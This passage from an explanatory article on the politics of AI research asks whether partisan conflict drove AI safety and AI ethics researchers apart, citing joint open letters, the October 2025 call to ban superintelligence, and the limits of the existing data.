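Safety and ethics researchers had also cooperated before they shared such an obvious opponent. In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues cited, as examples of broad collaboration, open letters on including general-purpose AI in European law, restricting deepfakes made without consent, and protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. All of these letters concerned specific rules, which are easier to agree on than whether extinction or discrimination matters more.

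The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence offers limited evidence on whether partisan conflict has divided safety and ethics researchers. The Future of Life Institute organised it, as it had the pause letter, but the new text gave more space to harms short of extinction, including economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties and dignity. The call drew support across party lines but did less to bring the two research fields together. The most prominent computer scientists who signed, such as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had already been warning about loss of control. An ethics scholar who thinks superintelligence is hype has little reason to sign a ban on it, regardless of their views on Republicans.

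### Cause and effect

People who believe that partisan conflict did serious damage can argue that research papers are the wrong place to look for it, because papers take months to write and politicians seldom read them. Any distancing would appear first in lobbying meetings, grant applications and the names of institutes, where nobody has measured it systematically. Even if the figures are steady, the two fields might have been growing much closer without the conflict, since both now study how to give AI systems human values, explain their decisions and test them.

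However, ethics scholars' grievances have barely changed since March 2023. They still object to the safety field's funding, its predictions and its neglect of people whom AI harms now, and they would object even if neither political party had ever mentioned AI. The administration has also treated both fields as opponents at times, which gives them a reason to support each other.

The existing data can't show whether partisan conflict drove the two fields apart, because too much changed at once. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI safety gained far more money and students, and the partisan labels spread over the next three years. A better test would follow the same researchers from before 2023 until well after July 2025, and compare those in the United States with those in countries where the labels never caught on. If American safety researchers stopped working with ethics researchers while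 Canadian and German ones continued, partisan conflict would be a likely cause. No known study has done this. Such a study would still miss most of the people who lobby politicians, because they write few papers, and they have the most to gain from keeping the other field at a distance.
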